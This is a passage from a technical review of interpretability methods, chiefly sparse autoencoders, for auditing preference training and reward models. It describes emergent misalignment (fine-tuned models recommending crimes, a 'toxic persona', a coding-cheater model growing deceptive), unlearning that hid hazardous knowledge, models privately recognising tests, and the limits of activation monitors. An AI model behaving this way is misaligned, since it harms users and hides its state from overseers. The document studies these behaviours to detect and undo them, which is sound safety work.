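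For example, let β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and k = 2. Suppose that on the worse response two features have moved from strengths of 10 and 4 to 8 and 5, so D(y_l) = (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If D(y_w) is 1.5, δ is 0.05. Suppose also that, compared with the reference model, training has raised the better response's average log-probability by 0.1 and lowered the worse one's by 0.1. This contributes β × 0.2 = 0.02, which is less than δ. The loss is 0.708, compared with 0.683 without δ, so training can lower the loss by undoing some of the drift.

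DPO has no separate penalty of this kind. Its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but the loss uses only the probabilities of the two responses. TDPO (token-level DPO) adds an explicit KL term that compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. With Gemma's vocabulary, that is about 262 million values for a 1,024-token text. FPO instead compares a small set of averaged features and computes the reference values before training. It used about 17% less GPU memory than TDPO-2, the stronger version of TDPO, in part because it doesn't keep a second model loaded.

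The saving comes with a loss of detail. If a feature rises by 3 on one token and falls by 3 on another, its average doesn't change and D is zero, although a token-level KL term could register both changes. Yin and colleagues prove that the squared difference between SAE codes bounds the KL divergence, provided that the SAE reconstructs activations accurately and the models stay close. But the proof compares codes token by token, before any averaging, so it doesn't cover the penalty they use.

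### FPO's results

Yin and colleagues first trained base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ordinary conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs with each method. GPT-4 Turbo compared FPO's answers with those of the other models. The table gives FPO's win rates in per cent, so 50 is a tie. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical questions.

| FPO against | AlpacaEval 2, 2B | Arena-Hard, 2B | AlpacaEval 2, 9B | Arena-Hard, 9B |
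|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.1 | 53.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 50.8 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| TDPO-2 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 49.5 |

FPO improves win rates by over 5 points only against the model with no preference training, although the abstract reports that margin over state-of-the-art baselines. The sampling error is about 2 points on both benchmarks, so FPO and DPO are indistinguishable on either.

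FPO performs about as well as TDPO-2 and uses less memory. It ranked the better response higher in 64.1% of UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 64.2% for TDPO-2, 63.4% for SimPO and 59.9% for DPO. Its output was as diverse as TDPO-2's. Adding an ordinary KL penalty to SimPO gave 63.6%, so the feature penalty has little advantage over the obvious alternative. Constraining more layers made the results worse. With SAEs at layers 0, 12 and 25, accuracy fell to 51.4%, close to chance. The evaluation didn't include MMLU or GSM8K, so it doesn't show whether FPO would prevent the damage to arithmetic that FSRL caused.

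### Blocking what training can teach

Unlike a general KL penalty, the feature penalty can restrict selected features and leave the others free. In further experiments on Gemma 2 2B, Yin and colleagues found features related to a format, language or behaviour and penalised changes only to those.

| Features held back | Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON formatting | Accuracy at writing JSON when asked | 46% | 4% |
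| French | Replies in French | 80% | 3% |
| Safety | Attacks that succeeded | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful content | Attacks that succeeded | 30% | 5% |
| Positive sentiment | Positive replies | 65% | 5% |

These effects are far larger than FPO's gains in win rate, and some are fairly specific. With the French features held back, the model still replied in German 45% of the time and in Italian 50%. With the JSON features held back, it still scored 73% on writing in capitals.

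It is less clear what the penalty did. Holding a feature near its original strength should stop the model from learning something new. But 5% of replies were positive when positive sentiment was held back, and 93% were positive when negative sentiment was held back. The starting model can't have been close to both. Perhaps training strengthened whichever sentiment remained free to change. The paper doesn't report the starting rates, which would help settle this, or test equally large groups of unrelated features.

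*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) includes that kind of control for a related method, which blocks chosen SAE features while fine-tuning a medical model. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. The effect in that model therefore depended on which features were blocked, not just how many.

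### Auditing the trained weights

The SAILS paper does not make clear which weights the method changed. It lists only the attention output matrix as a target, at five layers of Gemma 2 9B. The paper's formula gives about 570,000 parameters for that setup, or 0.006% of the model, but the paper reports 0.19%. The reported figure matches rank-16 adapters on all four attention matrices in all 42 layers, and the 0.24% for Gemma 2 2B fits the same pattern. If the team trained all of those adapters, most of the adapter weights did not start from safety directions. FPO can change every weight in the model, and its drift measure covers only the strongest features at one layer.

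The labels explain little about either result. Wang and colleagues list five labelled features as examples, such as one for moral judgments, but these come from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18, where SAILS doesn't start an adapter in any of the three models. Li and colleagues found labels less useful than activation statistics for choosing safety features. When a language model picked the features from their labels, the combined score for safety and usefulness fell from 82.3 to 74.4 on Llama, and from 87.1 to 85.9 on Qwen3.5 9B.

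Neither paper tests how individual parts of the trained model affect its behaviour. Wang and colleagues multiplied 50 safety features in the original Gemma 2 2B by 2.5, which reduced the toxicity of its replies from 0.42 to 0.28. This suggests that the features affect the original model's output, but it doesn't show that the trained adapter works through them. To test that, one could remove the part of the adapter's output that lies in the starting subspace and measure how much of the safety gain disappears. FPO's targeted experiments show what happens when a penalty restricts certain features during training, but not what happens when those features are ablated afterwards.

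The same test on SAILS would also show how much of the safety gain the starting features leave unexplained. Any gain that remained would have to come from directions that training added or from other matrices. Those changes would need the same analysis as an ordinary LoRA adapter. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses SAEs to examine how such adapters affect activations.

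## Auditing preference training in the weights themselves

SAILS and FPO produce an ordinary retrained model, as does nearly all preference training in practice. The advantage of auditing this model directly, rather than studying an adapter like FSRL's, is that it is the model people will use. The auditor can still use features to compare the model before and after training, or to examine the reward that training will optimise. The best evidence that this works is OpenAI's study of "persona" features, although the behaviour it explained was unusually easy to detect.

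### One dictionary, two models

The simplest comparison uses a single SAE, usually one trained on the original model. The auditor runs the same texts through the model before and after training, encodes both sets of activations, and lists the features whose average strength changed most.

An activation is the sum of the decoder's constant, the active features' directions and the error. If training changes a token's activation from x to x′, the change therefore splits exactly into two parts:

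x′ − x = Σ_i (f′_i − f_i) d_i + (e′ − e)

The constant cancels, leaving a list of labelled feature changes and a remainder that the dictionary missed. If the remainder is large, the list describes poorly what training did, even if its labels look sensible.

If training creates a feature that the old dictionary lacks, the error is likely to be large. The new feature would appear partly in the error and partly as small changes in old features that point in a similar direction. Someone who read only the list would therefore describe the new feature in terms of old ones. FSRL avoids this problem only because it freezes the model.

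The alternative is a crosscoder, a joint dictionary like the one Sinha and colleagues trained. A feature whose vector is long in the trained model and close to zero in the original may be new, or it may be an artefact of the sparsity penalty. A new crosscoder must also be trained for each pair of models, while one SAE can be used for many comparisons.

### Do LoRA adapters create new features?

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, a single-author study from May 2026, concludes that an existing SAE dictionary misses much of what an adapter adds. The author trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model-written answers. At six layers, the author subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones and passed the difference through the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. New SAEs were also trained on the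 differences alone.

The table gives the results for rank 4. The error is relative to the length of the difference, so an SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1.

| Layer | Average length of the difference | Error, Gemma Scope | Error, new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.1 | 2.46 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 1.57 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 61.3 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| 22 | 80.7 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 188.3 | 1.26 | 0.57 |
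| 38 | 321.1 | 1.14 | 0.61 |

At every layer and rank, Gemma Scope did worse than returning zero. The new SAEs had 46% to 86% less error on text that neither they nor the adapters were trained on. The author warns that safety audits based on Gemma Scope may miss what an adapter does.

But the method feeds the SAE something it was never meant to encode. It passes the difference itself through the SAE, instead of encoding the two activations and subtracting the codes, so the decoder's constant doesn't cancel. The numbers suggest that this matters a great deal. If the SAE's output is roughly perpendicular to the difference, its length is

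‖x′ − x‖ · √(error² − 1)

At layer 5 this gives 40.7, 40.8, 41.6 and 42.3 for the four adapters. The SAE's output was apparently almost the same size whichever adapter produced the difference, as it would be if most of that output were the constant. The high errors may therefore be weak evidence about whether the dictionary has the right features.

The geometric evidence has a similar problem. For each feature in the new SAEs, the author found the most similar direction in Gemma Scope, and the average cosine similarity was about 0.071. The study compares this with a baseline of about zero, which applies to a single random pair and not to the best match out of 16,384. In 3,584 dimensions, the best of that many random matches would have a similarity of about 0.07. The main directions of the two dictionaries were about 74 degrees apart on average, compared with about 77 degrees for random subspaces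 of the same size.

Entirely new features would match no better than chance, but so would unused ones, since a feature that never becomes active in training keeps its random starting direction. The author notes that another check is missing, a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the original model, which would show how much dictionaries differ when the model has not changed.

Although the training loss had roughly halved, the adapters also produced the same outputs as the original model on the test prompts, so there was no new behaviour to trace to the new features. The experiment used one random seed and one dataset of ordinary instructions, without preference pairs. It shows that an auditor shouldn't run activation differences through an ordinary SAE, but not how often training creates features that the SAE lacks.

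### The personas behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) encoded the activations of both models to explain a change in behaviour. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, when fine-tuned on code with security holes, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment.

The OpenAI team reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight other domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples in each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not become misaligned. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. This is closer to preference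 training, because the model learns from a score rather than from malicious examples. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

To find the cause, the team worked in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's own pre-training data.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the original model and nine misaligned ones, ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
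3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten features and read the texts that activate them most.

The most effective feature, number 10 in the ranking, is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the others concern sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the team's comparison across domains, how much the feature strengthened also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

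The team's explanation is that the model learned many characters in pre-training, including unpleasant ones. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, which lowers the training loss. The character also has other habits, so the model gets worse in ways that don't appear in that data.

The steering tests provide causal evidence for this account, which comparing feature strengths alone could not, but they don't show how much of the misalignment is due to the feature. Subtracting a strong direction for toxic speech could improve a model's behaviour even if training had worsened it in some other way, much as clamping a refusal feature made Phi-3 refuse harmless requests too. Returning the feature on each token to its strength before fine-tuning, and no lower, would better measure its contribution.

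A single feature can't fully explain the fine-tuned models' bad behaviour, because none of the models had a mixture of bad behaviours that matched the effect of any one feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

### Finding the problem early, and undoing it

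The search relied on questions already known to bring out the misbehaviour, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning texts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. An auditor who read the labels of those 100 might well have become suspicious, but would still have needed to test for the behaviour to confirm what the features did.

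The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. The team mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. With only 5% bad examples, the misalignment score was still zero, but the feature's activation had already risen substantially. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive in other tests.

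Reversing the misalignment took little training. Starting from the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the team fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. The misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5%, although the original problem had nothing to do with health. Fine-tuning has a practical advantage over feature steering because the repaired model needs no SAE or extra computation when it runs.

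On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so unrelated good examples seem to suppress the general persona more than the specific habit.

OpenAI's team calls this audit relatively straightforward. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. Preference training for a general assistant is longer and changes many behaviours at once, so a harmful change may not be among the largest. The team suggests that auditing such training may require crosscoders.

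### Separating the signal from the subject matter

Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original has another weakness. Fine-tuning on bad health advice will strengthen features for medicine as well as any features for bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by training a second model on good answers in the same domain. It ranks features by

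Δ_i = average strength in the misaligned model − average strength in the benign model

Changes caused by the subject matter then largely cancel out. The study takes the 200 features with the largest positive differences in each domain, prioritizes those that recur across domains, and has people make the final selection. The features with the largest negative differences are candidates for steering a misaligned model back into alignment.

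Preference training would need a different control. One option is to train a second model on the same pairs with randomly shuffled labels, so that it learns no consistent preference. Features that changed in both models would reflect exposure to the text, and the remaining differences would be better evidence of what the first model learned from the preference labels. Running this comparison on UltraFeedback would test FSRL's conclusion about style without an adapter.

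An old SAE is good enough for such comparisons if training mainly reuses features the model already has, as it seems to in emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, then intervenes on them and compares the effects with those of matched random directions. This is stronger evidence than finding the directions in an already misaligned model, because fine-tuning can't have created directions that were extracted before it began. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pre-training. Both results come from deliberately trained test cases, so they support using an old SAE after brief fine-tuning more than after a long run of reinforcement learning.

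### Reading the reward before training

An auditor can also start earlier, with the reward model that will grade the responses. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would capture the meaning of a whole sentence. They then removed the layers above the SAE and computed the reward as

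r = Σ_i w_i z_i

where z_i is the strength of feature i on the response's last token and w_i is a learned weight. One feature labelled as calculations and programming has a weight of 0.00080, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088. If a response activated the first at strength 10 and the second at 5, they would contribute about 0.0036 to the reward between them.

The breakdown is exact, unlike an explanation added to an ordinary reward model afterwards, but it can be long. In the published settings, the larger version has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which are active on a response. An auditor can sort all the weights to see what the model rewards in general, or list the active features to see why one response scored higher than another.

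Making the reward model interpretable did not seem to make its scores worse. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer the right response, the 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6. Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional model nearly twice its size, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer, the score fell to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore help, but the model can achieve much of its performance without them because training also adjusts every layer below the SAE.

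That adjustment again raises the problem that a feature's meaning could drift, because the encoder stays frozen while the activations it reads change. The team at least labelled the features after training, so the labels describe the finished reward model.

Feature labels need checking here, as elsewhere in this literature. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" has one of the larger positive weights among the paper's examples, but one of the three printed texts that activate it is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. If the feature often responds to such lines, the reward model is rewarding polite endings, even though the label suggests it is rewarding ethics. An auditor can easily investigate this in SARM by setting the feature's weight to zero and seeing which responses lose reward.

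Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by increasing the weight of one safety feature. The rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while the rewards for other responses barely changed. Part of this result follows from the formula, since changing a feature's weight can't affect a response on which the feature is inactive. But the experiment shows that the feature was mostly inactive on those other responses, as it should have been.

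### A sparse reward model that is harder to read

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE mainly to reduce training. It selects the 128 features whose activity is most skewed towards better responses and the 128 most skewed towards worse ones. It then takes the dot product of a response's last activation with each of the 256 feature directions, and trains a small network of about 130,000 parameters to turn these numbers into a score. The language model itself needs no fine-tuning.

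The table shows how often reward models with different inputs chose the better response, in per cent, using Gemma 2 9B. The three datasets cover general safety, adversarial prompts and truthfulness.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products with selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
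| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions lose only 1.4 to 2.9 points, so most of the accuracy does not depend on finding meaningful features. The whole activation does as well as the sparse features or slightly better. Liu and colleagues argue that the sparse version generalises better, because using it as the reward model to filter DPO data improved results by 0.3 to 1.2 points more than using the whole activation. That difference is too small to be conclusive on test sets of about 1,000 examples.

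SparseRM is also less interpretable than its name suggests. The dot products are nonzero for nearly every response, even when the feature is inactive in the SAE, so a label based on when the feature is active may not describe them. The small network then combines all 256 dot products. SARM's sum is a much better basis for an audit.

Auditing a reward model shows what it rewards, but a language model can earn the same reward in many ways, so the trained model still needs its own audit. DPO and SimPO have no separate reward model, so the corresponding step is to audit the preference pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* does this by describing the differences between responses with a few sparse features. Such a description can reveal before training that a dataset favours, for example, a particular tone.

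### Two dictionaries, two accounts

Anything arbitrary about the dictionary affects all these audits. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. TopK SAEs varied more than those trained with the older sparsity penalty. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, but that people shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of what the model uses.

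If two SAEs of the same model share fewer than a third of their features, a new SAE trained on an adapter's differences would look unfamiliar even if the adapter had reused old features. Interpreting the LoRA study's results therefore requires a comparison between two SAEs of the original model, which the study lacks.

The choice of SAE dictionary matters less for a causal finding. The toxic persona direction changes GPT-4o's behaviour whether or not another SAE would represent it as a single feature. A different dictionary might have split it into three features or merged it with sarcasm, and the auditor would then have described the same effect slightly differently. Failing to find a suspicious feature is much weaker evidence, because another dictionary might contain one. Before reporting that training introduced no problem, an auditor should repeat the search with several dictionaries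 and measure the remaining error in each.

### Back to individual neurons

A model's own neurons avoid this problem because there is only one set, and it comes with the model. They also suit comparisons before and after training. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 has the same position in both models, so an auditor can directly compare its incoming weights, output vector and activations. The output vector determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so if it has barely changed, the neuron probably still has the same function.

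One neuron that Shone and Dunlap discuss in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the Gospel writer and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. This is another case where a label based on activating texts would mislead an auditor, because the inputs look unrelated even though the neuron has the same effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, so neurons in different layers may be easier to compare than features from separate SAEs.

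In Shone and Dunlap's safety experiments, neurons chosen from their descriptions and output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but they did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons to audit fine-tuned models that had hidden triggers, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. When they examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, which a behavioural test alone could have missed.

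Other work in 2026 suggests that neurons are more usable than researchers once assumed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes them as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) steered three models by changing between 1 and 64 coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, which they also call neurons. Changing these coordinates, fewer than 0.1% of the total, was usually enough to make the model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. They had to optimise the changes jointly because some neurons that looked helpful by themselves lowered the score of the correct answer.

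An audit of individual neurons can still be very long. In a sparsity test by Tigges and colleagues, described by inneratom-ai, keeping only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Across all layers, that is thousands of neurons per token, compared with about 95 edits for FSRL's final adapter. An auditor has to examine only the neurons that training changed, but nobody has shown that this list would be short after full preference training.

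The audit also depends on which weights the training changed. Some LoRA adapters, including those in the May study, change only the attention matrices. The MLP neurons then keep the same weights, so comparing their weights would show no difference. The auditor would have to compare the neurons' activations and separately work out what the attention layers now do differently.

### What Anthropic uses for monitoring

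Anthropic did much of the early work on SAEs, but its interpretability team now concentrates less on fully explaining models and more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

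One reason to examine a model's internals is that developers may soon learn less from what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team also increasingly has to explain real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

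Lindsey describes tools that translate activations into text as the most promising for monitoring. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are one such tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds each NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained with reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. An NLA therefore has the same basic form as an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active features.

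In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. On a benchmark in which automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with an NLA outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the training data. This setup is closer to an outside auditor's situation than that of OpenAI's persona study, which started from a known behaviour.

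A paragraph from an NLA can describe combinations of concepts that no single SAE feature represents, and nobody has to label it. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction of activations, so a description can be fluent and partly wrong. It also has no feature strength that the auditor can set to zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods partly for this reason. An NLA learns from one model's activations, so before using it after further preference training, an auditor must check that it still reconstructs the new activations, as with an old SAE.
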